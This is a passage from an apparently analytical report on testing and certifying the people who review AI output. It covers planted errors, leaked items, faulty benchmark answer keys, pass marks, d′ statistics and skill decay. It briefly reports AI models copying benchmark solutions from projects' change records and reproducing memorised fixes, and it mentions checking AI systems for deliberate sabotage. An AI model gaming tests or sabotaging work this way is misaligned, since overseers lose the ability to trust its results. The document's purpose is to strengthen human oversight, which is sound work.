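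The writer changes one line, so that the code randomly splits admissions instead of patients. A patient's March admission can now be in the training data and the May admission in the test data. If a test admission belongs to a patient with one other admission, there is an 80% chance that the other one is in the training data. With two others, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Statisticians call this a data leak, and it means the model can score well by matching returning patients on age, postcode and chronic illnesses, so its score exaggerates how well it would do with new patients.

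Next the writer reruns the altered code and replaces every number and chart with its output. If the old numbers stayed in, a candidate could notice the mismatch without understanding the leak. Say the score rises from 0.71 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The writer repeats the comparison with twenty other random splits to check that the rise isn't luck. If the score hardly moves, a reviewer who approves the analysis has made a defensible decision, and the writer needs a different dataset.

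Candidates must be able to find the fault from what they receive, which is the code, the report and a description of the data. The description mentions that patients can appear more than once. An answer gets credit if it identifies the overlap of patients between the two sets. "The score looks too good" gets no credit, because a candidate could write that about any analysis. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI checkers on 65 planted code defects. One checker rejected 46 of the defective changes, but two of those rejections did not name the planted defect, so a rejection alone does not show that a reviewer found the fault.

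Some candidates receive the sound version instead, and nobody receives both. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a similar design to test AI systems on scientific papers. The researchers prepared one clean copy and three faulty copies of each paper, and spread twelve errors across the faulty copies so that none had an unrealistic number.

Before the item goes into use, a few specialists who don't know about the planted defect review both versions. They may well find other faults. In the astrophysics project, AI checkers rejected supposedly defect-free changes 113 times, and most of the objections named real weaknesses in the code or its tests. The project's trusted, human-written code also contained an indexing error. If the specialists find a genuine fault, the writer repairs both versions and tries again. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which measured an AI checker on 90 mistakes planted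 in copies of papers, left any existing mistakes out of the count. That is reasonable for measuring a hit rate, but it would be unfair in an examination that also counts false alarms, because a candidate could lose marks for reporting a real mistake.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Test writers tend to plant mistakes they already know about, such as the data leaks described in textbooks, but current models may make quite different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Together the systems found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. It's plausible that human reviewers have the same blind spot, since a missing sentence leaves nothing on the page to look suspicious. A test made up entirely of altered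 numbers would not show whether they do. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* gives the same warning about its own planted errors.

A certifying body could measure the mismatch with the kind of test set Ghanem proposes, which combines a model's own errors, errors from an independent source and error-free controls. The measure is a checker's miss rate on the model's own errors divided by its miss rate on the independent ones. If a reviewer misses 20% of the seeded errors and 35% of the model's, the ratio is 1.75, and a score based on seeded errors alone would overstate how well the reviewer catches the model's errors. Ghanem mainly wants to know whether an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks, and has not tried the measure on anyone. The ratio would also be very uncertain with only 20 or 30 of the model's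 own errors, but a few dozen are much easier to collect than enough for a whole examination.

Writers can make plants more realistic by copying the mechanism of a recent failure. Suppose users report that a model cites real papers for claims the papers don't make. The writer takes a verified report on another subject, finds a sentence that its citation supports, and rewrites it to claim slightly more than the cited paper does. The item tests the new kind of error, and candidates can't look up the incident that inspired it.

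Another method is to give the current model questions with known answers and keep its wrong answers. Checking against the answer key identifies the errors, so nobody has to review thousands of sound outputs to find them. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) is a good example, although it tested models, not reviewers. In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers, and testers put each question to three models 20 times. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, gave 1,306 answers, of which 294 were correct and about 1,000 were wrong. The reasoning behind many of the wrong answers presumably looks plausible.

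The supply of wrong answers shrinks as models improve. By late September the best models, which could also search the web and run code, solved 91 of the same 100 questions in a single run, leaving at most nine wrong answers each. A test writer can switch to harder questions, but a model's mistakes at the limit of its ability may differ from its slips in routine work, which is what most approvers check.

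### Leaked items, recognisable plants and AI help

Candidates who have taken an examination can tell others what was in it. Suppose the certifying body has a bank of 600 items and draws 60 at random for each candidate. Someone who learns one earlier candidate's items can expect to see six of them. If ten earlier candidates pool their items, they cover about 65% of the bank (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the next candidate can expect to recognise 39 of the 60. The body therefore needs a steady supply of new items and a way to detect leaks. If candidates suddenly do much better on old items but not on new ones, the old ones have probably leaked.

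Items can leak into AI systems too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks in a public benchmark. One did so when given only the task's identification number. If a candidate uses such a model in an examination of assisted review, the model may already contain the answer. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, recommend keeping the items secret but publishing the procedures, such as how the organisers choose experts and check for leaks. The same approach seems right for tests of reviewers, with a few retired items published as examples.

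Even if the items are kept secret, reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, just as airport screeners may come to recognise the pictures in a small library of threat images. A planted error may be the only sentence in a different style, or every document may contain exactly one, so candidates stop reading once they find it. Test writers can make harmless edits to the sound items too, and vary the number of errors from none to several. They should also remove the file's history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a benchmark in which some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A person could do the same with a document's tracked edits. The certifying body could also give the items to people who know nothing about the subject. If they pick out faulty items much better than chance, the items probably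 contain clues to which ones are faulty.

Candidates may also get help from an AI during the test. The best single system in Litvak's experiment caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, so a candidate who pasted each paper into it could do well without reading any of them. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which might expose such a candidate. Still, an exam of unaided review is worth little unless candidates are supervised and use computers without access to AI. For assisted review, the certifying body can supply the tool, record its answer to every item in advance, and include cases where it is wrong, so that every candidate sees the same misleading suggestions.

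### When the answer key is wrong

Two audits of AI benchmarks in 2026 found far more faulty items than their creators had expected. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark and developed it with funding from OpenAI, posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the correction of 12 June, which fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. A typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, which helps explain why the people who vetted them missed so many errors.

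SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real projects, failed differently. Hidden tests decide whether an AI's code is correct. OpenAI created the set in 2024 to get rid of faulty tasks, and three engineers independently checked each one. In the audit of February 2026, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. That rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose these 138 because o3 had struggled with them. But even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the 500 tasks would be faulty.

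In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to write a tool that reads a certain kind of annotation in Python code. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so working code that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. An answer key for reviewers can have the same problems. For instance, it might accept only the writer's wording of a fault, or require candidates to enforce a requirement that nobody gave them.

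Errors in the answer key narrow the gap between strong and weak candidates' scores. Suppose candidates judge items as faulty or sound, the key is wrong on a share e of the items, and the candidates' mistakes are unrelated to the key's. If one candidate judges 95% of the items correctly and another 80%, the gap between their scores shrinks from 15 points to 15 × (1 − 2e). If 10% of the key is wrong, they score 86% and 74%, which is tolerable. If 40% is wrong, they score 59% and 56%, which is barely enough to distinguish them.

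OpenAI's way of choosing tasks suggests where to look for bad keys. When strong candidates repeatedly fail an item that weaker ones pass, a bad key is a likely cause. This won't reveal a key that is too lenient, because people rarely complain about marks they didn't deserve. SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, also had lenient keys. In the later audit, the most common fault engineers found was tests that let incomplete solutions through, which affected 9.4% of tasks. They judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken overall, while an AI-assisted review counted 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

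AI systems can help find faulty answer keys, provided that people make the final decision. After an AI review flagged 16 possible problems in the Leipzig questions, the organisers removed three questions and revised others. The writers later corrected four more answers. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, and the fourth did not. A certifying body could likewise treat a candidate's appeal as a reason to recheck the question, and re-mark everyone who took it if the key was wrong.

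### Who can write the hardest items

Esposito and Zhang argue that good benchmark items will become steadily more expensive. In their model, an item's power to separate strong AI systems from weak ones is

f(difficulty − ability) × (1 − exposure)

The function f is highest when an item's difficulty matches the ability of the systems it tests. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret item to 1 for an item that developers know completely. As AI improves, easy items stop distinguishing between systems, and only rare experts can write the replacements. Hiring more people of ordinary ability doesn't help, because they write more items of ordinary difficulty.

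Their evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. The premium over workers' usual pay was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of its tasks than for the easiest quarter. This fits the argument, but the data show what one vendor paid for difficult work in general, and few of those workers may have been writing test items. The Leipzig questions are better evidence. Five leading models and their predecessors failed to solve 41 of the 100 in May, and by the end of September only one remained unsolved. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research have reached their limit for testing the best models. But they excluded open problems and unpublished results, so mathematicians could still write harder questions of other kinds.

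The shortage should be less severe for tests of reviewers, because the items have to match the reviewers' ability, which doesn't jump with every new model. Planting a fault is also much easier than finding it. A competent analyst can write the data leak described above in an afternoon, and an experienced reviewer can still miss it. Rare experts are needed to verify the original material and to decide whether an unexpected objection is correct. In the most advanced work, these experts may be the same few people the scheme is supposed to test, and there are some cases that no expert can settle.

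### Questions without one right answer

The cases so far have had right answers, even if those were hard to know. But preference raters also judge tone, length and how cautious an answer should be, and qualified people disagree about these for good reasons. Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. Tallam points out that five reviewers with the same misunderstanding will agree perfectly and all be wrong. She also cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts, in which more than half didn't report whether their human reviewers agreed and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

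Her example is a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen could miss the deadline. A majority vote would hide that they were judging different things. Somebody has to decide what the chatbot is for, write that into the reviewers' instructions, and recheck earlier verdicts. After that, the item has a right answer and an examiner can use it.

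Other disagreements remain even with better instructions. For example, reviewers may split over whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund immediately or try to fix the problem first. Tallam regards this as a policy decision that the company should make itself rather than leave to a vote among contractors. Once the company has decided, an examiner can test whether reviewers apply the policy correctly, and the certificate should name the policy. Passing shows that a reviewer can follow the company's rule, which is useful to know even if the rule is a bad one.

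Where no institution has the authority to decide which answer is correct, using a single answer key does harm. Suppose 60% of qualified raters prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer brief ones, and the examiner treats the majority view as correct. Raters who consistently prefer brief answers get every such item wrong. If enough of these items count towards the result, they fail, and nearly all the certified raters prefer detail. A reward model trained on their choices would then predict that almost everyone prefers detail. The examiner would have selected raters for agreeing with the majority and removed information that the developer was paying to collect.

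Items like these can still be useful if the examiner doesn't score the preference itself. Some raters prefer whichever answer appears first, even when the examiner swaps the order, and some praise an answer for a warning it doesn't contain. Neither mistake is a matter of opinion about length, and an examiner can mark both as errors without deciding which answer is better.

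## Scoring reviewers and setting the pass mark

A certifying body that has built a set of cases with known answers can count how many faulty items and how many sound ones each candidate flags. To decide which results are good enough for a certificate, it needs a target that reflects the consequences of mistakes, and a test long enough to show whether a candidate meets it.

### From a target to a required score

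Suppose an employer wants reviewers who find 90% of errors and wrongly flag no more than 5% of sound items. Sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) minus z(false-alarm rate). The bell curve is symmetrical, so subtracting z(0.05) is the same as adding z(0.95), and the definition becomes a formula for the sensitivity the job requires:

d′ needed = z(1 − false-alarm rate) + z(hit rate)

For this employer the sum is 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. A candidate's rates in the examination can differ from those two. Someone who finds 96% of errors and wrongly flags 12% of sound items also has a d′ of 2.93, and could meet the target by demanding a little more evidence before flagging.

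| Hit rate wanted | d′ needed at 20% false alarms | At 5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| 80% | 1.68 | 2.49 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 2.12 | 2.93 | 3.61 |
| 99% | 3.17 | 3.97 | 4.65 |

Catching the last few errors is hard. At 5% false alarms, raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% takes about as much extra sensitivity as raising it from 59% to 90%. Some jobs may still need 99%. Gan and Gan use it as their example of a strict target for people who check for deliberate sabotage by an AI system, where one successful attempt can be enough to do the damage.

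### Choosing the target from the cost of mistakes

Choosing between these targets requires comparing the harm of a missed error with the cost of a false alarm. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 hospital discharge letters, and ten contain a wrong dose. A false alarm costs $20, because a pharmacist has to check a letter that was fine. A missed error costs $2,000 on average in further treatment. Without review, the ten errors would cost $20,000.

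The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.93 who reads the letters first with a high threshold for flagging and then with a lower one. The last column repeats the calculation for a more dangerous drug, where a missed error costs $20,000.

| False-alarm rate | Errors missed | False alarms | Total cost, $2,000 per miss | Total cost, $20,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 50 | $3,000 | $21,000 |
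| 20% | 0.2 | 198 | $4,300 | $7,700 |

The hospital does better at 5% false alarms for the cheaper errors, but it should have the same reviewer flag more freely for the dangerous drug. A more skilled reviewer, with a d′ of 3.97, finds 99% of the errors at 5% false alarms. That cuts the cost per 1,000 letters from $3,000 to about $1,200 for the cheaper errors, and from $7,700 to about $3,000 for the dangerous drug. A d′ of 3.97 is therefore worth requiring for the dangerous drug if finding or training such reviewers adds less than about $4,700 per 1,000 letters.

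These calculations depend on guesses about harm, and an average hides a single patient's death. They also require an estimate of how often errors occur, which is hardest to make for reviewers whose main job is to take over when an automated checker fails, because an organisation may have seen few failures or none. Gan and Gan point out that a fixed minimum, such as finding 90% of errors without the checker, avoids this problem because it applies no matter when the checker fails. Setting the minimum still requires a judgment about what harm is tolerable.

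### How panels set pass marks

Most certifying bodies ask a panel of experts to set the pass mark, usually by some version of the method William Angoff described in 1971, rather than calculating it from harm. The American Board of Radiology, for example, uses volunteers who already hold its certificate, according to Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*. The volunteers agree on what a qualified candidate knows and can do, and then judge how difficult each question is.

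In Angoff's original version, each panellist estimates the probability that a barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is that panellist's proposed score, and the panel's average is the recommended pass mark. For a test of reviewers, the panel would have to do this separately for faulty and sound items. Suppose five panellists expect a borderline reviewer to flag 78, 82, 85, 88 and 92 of 100 faulty items, an average of 85, and to wrongly flag an average of 8 of 100 sound ones. That gives a d′ of 1.04 + 1.41, or about 2.44. A reviewer with this score would find 79% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, well short of the 90% that the employer in the earlier example wanted.

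The panellists also disagree with one another. Ricker treats the standard deviation of their recommendations, here 5.4 items, as the uncertainty in the pass mark. Cizek (1996), in *Setting Passing Scores*, a teaching module on these methods, uses the more familiar standard error of the mean, which shrinks as the panel grows and is 2.4 items here. He adds that this formula assumes panellists are chosen randomly and independently, which organisers seldom do.

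Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018) note in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* that experts may rate a question as easier when they have the correct answer in front of them. This effect is probably stronger with planted errors, since a data leak looks obvious once somebody has pointed to the line. The panellists who set the pass mark should therefore review each item themselves before they see what is wrong with it.

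Measurement specialists have argued about whether any method of setting a pass mark finds a correct answer. Cizek recounts that one of them, Gene Glass, dismissed standard setting in 1978 as judgmental and capricious. Fabrey and colleagues consider it arbitrary but not capricious. Normally nothing outside the examination can prove one pass mark more correct than another, so they regard the final choice as a policy decision for the certifying body's board.

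Reviewer tests are unusual because hit rates and false-alarm rates translate fairly directly into missed errors and wasted checks. A board can ask how much harm to patients or customers a given pass mark would allow, which is difficult with a question about anatomy. A panel's pass mark depends on what experts expect of a borderline colleague, and those expectations may fall as the profession's unaided skill falls, whereas a target based on harm would not. It seems better to base the standard on harm and use the panel to check whether competent people can meet it. If they can't, the board learns that one reviewer is not enough protection, which a pass mark lowered to suit the candidates would hide.

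Employers who plant errors in the daily queue could also try the contrasting-groups method. The certifying body sorts candidates into qualified and unqualified by some measure other than the examination, then sets the pass mark at the score that misclassifies the fewest. Fabrey and colleagues say that programmes rarely use this method because such a measure seldom exists or costs too much to collect. A year's record of which planted errors each reviewer caught and missed might provide one.

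### What a longer test buys

Cizek quotes a distinction from another specialist, Michael Kane. The performance standard is the level of competence a job requires, and the passing score is the result a candidate must get on a particular test. For the employer in the first example, the standard is a true d′ of 2.93. The test only estimates a candidate's true d′, because a different sample of items would produce a different score.

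Gan and Gan measure this uncertainty with a standard approximation. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and φ the height of the bell curve, then

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) ÷ [faulty items × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [sound items × φ(z(F))²]

The standard error is the square root of the variance. For a reviewer who finds half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound items, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items gives a variance of 0.016 from the faulty items plus 0.045 from the sound ones, and so a standard error of about 0.25. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the sound items. This reviewer wrongly flags about five of them, but could easily flag three or seven by chance, and the score differs by 0.4 between those two counts. With 400 sound items, their contribution to the variance drops to 0.011 and the standard error to 0.16.

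That improvement takes a lot of time. At five minutes an item, a 200-item test lasts nearly 17 hours, and a 500-item test lasts nearly 42 hours, a full working week. An employer could spread the items over several months of ordinary work, but the result would measure the reviewer's average skill over those months.

A candidate may also flag no sound items, which leaves d′ undefined because z has no finite value at zero. The usual correction adds half a flag to the count and one item to the total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, applies it to both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. With no false alarms on 100 sound items, the corrected rate is 0.5 ÷ 101, or about 0.5%. The correction pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and its effect is largest in short tests.

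### People who pass or fail by chance

Suppose the body sets the passing score at the standard, 2.93. The table gives each reviewer's approximate chance of passing, assuming each wrongly flags 5% of sound items on average.

| True d′ | Errors found at 5% false alarms | Chance of passing, 100 faulty and 100 sound items | Chance of passing, 100 faulty and 400 sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 80% | 5% | 1% |
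| 2.93 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 3.2 | 94% | 83% | 89% |
| 3.5 | 97% | 96% | 98% |

A reviewer who exactly meets the standard fails half the time, and lengthening the test doesn't help. AERA's *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American testing standards, notes that measurement error in examinations generally matters most close to the pass mark. It recommends that testers report the standard error near the pass mark, or the share of candidates they would classify the same way on a second test. Either is more useful than an average error for all candidates.

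The effect of a 5% chance of wrongly passing depends on who applies. If 90 of 100 candidates have a true d′ of 2.5 and ten have 3.2, between four and five of the weaker candidates pass, along with about eight of the stronger ones. More than a third of the new certificates then belong to people below the standard. Unlimited retakes would let more of them pass, since someone with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 19% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, single out retakes as a special problem for the accuracy of pass/fail decisions.

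The board can raise the passing score above the standard to keep weaker candidates out. If it sets the score at 3.20, roughly one standard error higher, almost nobody with a true d′ of 2.5 passes, but half of the reviewers with a true d′ of 3.2 fail too. Fabrey and colleagues accept such adjustments as long as the board has a clear reason, such as the relative harm of passing an unqualified person and failing a qualified one. A hospital short of radiologists could reasonably lower the score, while a company checking an AI system for sabotage could reasonably raise it. Giving a second test to everyone who scores near the mark would reduce both kinds of mistake, and costs less than giving everyone a longer test.

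### Comparing people who saw different items

So far every candidate has faced items of the same difficulty. A body that draws each test from a large bank to limit leaks can't guarantee this, and one that keeps adding new errors certainly can't. Item response theory is the usual solution. It estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each person on a common scale, so that a score takes account of which items the person saw. In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model,

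probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a reviewer's ability equals an error's difficulty, the probability of finding the error is 50%. Suppose one reviewer finds 80% of a set of errors with difficulty 0, and another finds 70% of a set with difficulty 1. Solving the equation for ability gives 1.39 for the first reviewer, from ln(0.8/0.2), and 1.85 for the second, from 1 + ln(0.7/0.3), so the second reviewer is better despite the lower score.

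To put new items on the old scale, the body needs people to answer some old and some new items in the same sitting. Fabrey and colleagues warn against convening a new panel to set the pass mark for each version of a test, because panels vary. They prefer to carry the old standard over statistically, which is called equating, and cite a study in which equating with as few as 25 candidates kept the standard steadier than a new panel did. This is encouraging for a small profession, but an item's difficulty can still change after reviewers hear about a new kind of error or after the item leaks.

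Item response theory can also shorten a test. In the Rasch model, an item provides P(1 − P) of information about a person, where P is that person's probability of getting it right. An item that a borderline reviewer gets right half the time provides 0.25, about five times as much as one the same reviewer gets right 95% of the time. A body that mainly needs to separate passes from fails should therefore choose items that borderline reviewers get right about half the time. It then has to convert the score into a hit rate on ordinary errors, because a person who scores 50% on hard items doesn't necessarily miss half the errors they see at work.

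If the body applied the method only to faulty items, it would reward reviewers for flagging almost everything. It therefore has to model the flags on sound items too, and estimate each reviewer's threshold for flagging separately from their sensitivity to faults. The simple version of the method also assumes a single ability, but a reviewer who is excellent at spotting wrong doses may be poor at spotting data leaks, so those two skills probably need separate scores.

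### Why the examination flatters people

A test with equal numbers of faulty and sound items saves time, but it overstates the share of errors a reviewer will catch at work, because people flag less readily when errors are rare. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models tell AI-written text from human text, compares the models with an ideal judge who adjusts fully when AI-written texts become more or less common. If a reviewer with a d′ of 2.93 adjusted as fully when moving from the test to a queue with 1% errors, the share of errors they caught would fall from 90% to about 39%.

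The real drop is probably smaller, but it is still a good reason not to print "finds 90% of errors" on a certificate. The certificate should give the d′, and the employer should tell reviewers how many false alarms it will accept in return for fewer misses.

Someone has to check that reviewers follow this instruction. A short examination is not enough, because at 1% prevalence a 200-item test contains only two errors. Planting errors in the ordinary queue can show how many a reviewer catches there, though planting many makes errors less rare and probably lowers the reviewer's threshold. Comparing d′ at work with d′ in the examination helps show whether a low hit rate comes from a high threshold or from poorer attention.

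### Testing with and without the AI tool

To test reviewers with and without their AI checker, a scheme can use Gan and Gan's method, which compares the two scores as d′², the unit in which evidence adds up in their model. In their simulation, the reviewers with the intermediate checker find 50.0% of errors unaided and 91.1% with it, both at 5% false alarms:

| Condition | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|
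| Without the checker | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 2.993 | 8.96 |
| Difference, the checker's contribution | | 6.25 |

With the checker, these reviewers just exceed the score of 2.93 required for a 90% hit rate. Without it they fall far short, with a squared score of 2.71 against the required 8.56. Someone with no training in the task would have a squared score of 0.25, so specialist skill accounts for the other 2.46. To meet the target without the checker, the reviewers would need 8.31 from specialist skill, about 3.4 times as much.

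Anyone with an unaided d′ of at least 1.52 can reach 2.93 with this checker, but a reviewer at 1.52 finds only about 45% of errors alone. If the employer expects reviewers to keep working when the checker is down, the scheme needs one minimum score with the checker and another without it. The two tests also need different items, because candidates would remember errors the checker had pointed out.

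The examiner can then score the checker alone on the same cases. In the model, the checker's own d′² should equal the 6.25 it adds to the reviewers' d′². If the reviewers' assisted d′ were only 2.6, the checker would be adding 2.6² − 2.71, or 4.05, about a third less than the model predicts. Either the reviewers and the checker rely on overlapping evidence, or the reviewers use the checker's evidence badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the same two possibilities. In its model, people and AI build their judgments from a common pool of cues, so an accurate AI is of little use to someone who already has most of the cues it uses.

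A shortfall can also arise simply because the checker reports only "pass" or "fail", which discards some of its evidence before anyone sees it. The equality holds for a checker that reports a graded level of suspicion. A surplus is also possible, and would suggest that people and the checker make each other more effective in ways the simple sum leaves out.

An examiner can test whether reviewers defer to the checker by recording their verdicts before and after they see its answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection to the cases where the two disagree. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer accepts the checker's answer in 80% of disagreements where it is right and 60% where it is wrong. The reviewer's d′ for using advice is 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59, which means they follow the checker almost regardless of whether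 it is right. A colleague who accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones scores 1.68. The pattern is different when the reviewer and the checker rely on overlapping evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes before either has seen the other's answer.

One person's results are too noisy to justify an accusation. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items in each condition, the difference between the two squared scores has a standard error of about 1.8, nearly as large as the shortfall of 2.2 in the example. Averaging the difference over 20 reviewers reduces the standard error to about 0.4, so the comparison works better as a check on a team and its tool. Repeating the checker's own test on new cases from current work is also worthwhile. Gan and Gan note that a drop in the checker's score can reveal an unnoticed failure, for instance after the work has changed from what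 the checker was built to handle.

### When the two curves have different widths

All these calculations assume equal variance, meaning that suspicion varies as much among faulty items as among sound ones. Real errors may well vary more, since some are glaring and others nearly invisible. Suppose a reviewer's suspicion has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for faulty items, against 0 and 1 for sound items. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms yields a d′ of 2.55, while one that gives 20% yields 2.28. If the pass mark were 2.4, the reviewer would pass with the first threshold and fail with the second, despite having the same ability.

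An examiner can detect unequal variance by asking candidates how confident they are in each verdict. Counting only the most confident flags gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and including less confident ones gives others. When the examiner plots z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate), equal variance produces a straight line with a slope of 1. In this example the slope would be 0.67.

If the slope is clearly different from 1, Gan and Gan recommend a measure that allows for unequal variance. One option is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen sound one, which doesn't depend on where the reviewer sets the threshold. *Represented but misread* derives its d′ from this probability. For the reviewer in the example, the probability is 95%, which converts to a d′ of 2.35 at either threshold. A scheme that uses this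 score has to check separately that reviewers can meet the target at the false-alarm rate their employer allows, because two people with the same score may perform differently at that rate.

### Separating decline from chance

Retesting a reviewer some months later may not reliably show whether their skill has declined, because both scores have the same uncertainty. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a reviewer who gets no practice or training loses 0.37 of the 2.46 in one period. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, so it could easily miss that loss or show one that hadn't happened.

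Their solution is to pool many people's repeated scores and estimate how far each person's latest score depends on the previous one and on recorded practice and training. A stronger link between the two scores indicates that more skill survives from one test to the next. Chance errors in the earlier score weaken this link and make skill seem to fade faster than it does. To correct for this, the examiner splits the earlier test into two independent halves and uses one half to predict the other, which filters out luck that affected only one half. The method requires records of what people actually practised, which an employer that keeps only attendance lists and job titles won't have.

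## When to retest reviewers, with a complete scheme worked through

A certificate can go out of date because the reviewer has lost skill, or because a new version of the AI makes errors that are harder to find. Tests on fixed dates can catch a gradual loss of skill, but the release of a new version should trigger a test of whether reviewers can find its errors. Gaube and colleagues similarly divide monitoring in compliance oversight into scheduled checks, such as periodic audits, and conditional checks that follow a serious incident or a regulator's notice.

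A retest that contains both old and new kinds of error can show whether a reviewer is catching fewer errors because she has lost skill or because the model now fails differently. Suppose a code reviewer found 90% of the errors in January and finds 66% of the new model's errors in June. If she still finds 90% of errors like January's, her skill is intact and she needs to learn how the new model fails. If she now finds fewer of those too, she has lost skill and needs practice. A test with only old errors would miss the change in the model, and a test with only new errors would not show why her score fell.

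### How long unaided skill lasts

Gan and Gan use the word capability for the amount by which a reviewer's unaided d′² exceeds an untrained person's. In their illustration, finding 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate takes a capability of 8.31. Suppose a share q of a reviewer's capability survives each month without practice. A reviewer who starts with capability K has K × q left after one month, and K × qᵗ after t months. If the job requires a capability of R, the reviewer stays above it for as long as K × qᵗ is at least R. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives:

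longest safe interval = ln(K / R) ÷ ln(1 / q)

As a hypothetical example, take a reviewer with a capability of 10.5, who finds about 95% of errors at 5% false alarms, and suppose 97% of capability survives each month. Then ln(10.5 / 8.31) is 0.234 and ln(1 / 0.97) is 0.0305, so the reviewer falls to the required level after about 7.7 months. The answer depends heavily on the survival rate, which nobody has measured for reviewers of AI output:

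| Capability that survives each month | Longest safe interval |
|---|---|
| 99% | 23 months |
| 97% | 7.7 months |
| 95% | 4.6 months |
| 90% | 2.2 months |

An organisation could estimate the rate with Gan and Gan's method of pooling repeated scores. With tests six months apart, the method gives q⁶, where q is the share that survives each month, so a result of 0.83 would mean that q is about 97%.

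The interval also depends on how far above the requirement the reviewer starts. If reviewers keep 97% of their capability each month, a yearly test is frequent enough only for those who start at about 12 or higher, where 12 means finding 97% of errors. No interval is safe for someone who only just passed. The employer's tolerance for false alarms matters even more. If the employer accepts a false alarm rate of 20%, the required capability drops from 8.31 to 4.26, and the reviewer in the example can go about 30 months without practice.

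A single person's test result is too imprecise for this formula. With 100 faulty and 100 sound items, a capability of 10.5 has a standard error of about 2. The safe interval is about one month if the true value is one standard error lower, and about 13 months if it is one standard error higher. Averaging the results of 20 reviewers narrows that range to between six and nine months. The formula can therefore help set a schedule for a team, but an expiry date calculated for each individual would be mostly noise. An average can hide a weak reviewer, so a team schedule still needs some check on individuals between tests.

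All these intervals hold only if nobody practises. A reviewer with a capability of 8.31 who loses 3% a month loses about 0.25 in the first month, so practice that adds 0.25 a month would keep the reviewer at that level indefinitely. Nobody knows how many unaided reviews this would take. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations set a minimum volume of unaided checking, instead of a number of hours, based on the share of errors people must find.

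### Leaving time to retrain

A test that finds a reviewer exactly at the required level comes too late if retraining takes months. Gan and Gan give an example in which a job requires a capability of 1, people lose 10% of their capability each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. If people are at exactly 1 when the checker fails, they fall to 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three, all below the requirement. To stay at or above 1 until the training takes effect, they have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372.

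Allowing time for retraining shortens the interval between tests, by the same arithmetic. If the hypothetical code reviewer needs four months to retrain, retraining has to start while capability is still 8.31 ÷ 0.97³, or about 9.1. The reviewer reaches that level after 4.7 months, three months before falling below the requirement.

An organisation needs less reserve skill if some people are already in training, if checking by hand during the failure keeps reviewers in practice, or if the failure ends before new training would take effect. It can also delay decisions or have somebody else check the work. These alternatives are often cheaper than maintaining extra skill, but they have to be available on the day the checker fails. For example, contractors are little help if finding and training them takes four months.

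### When a release makes errors subtler

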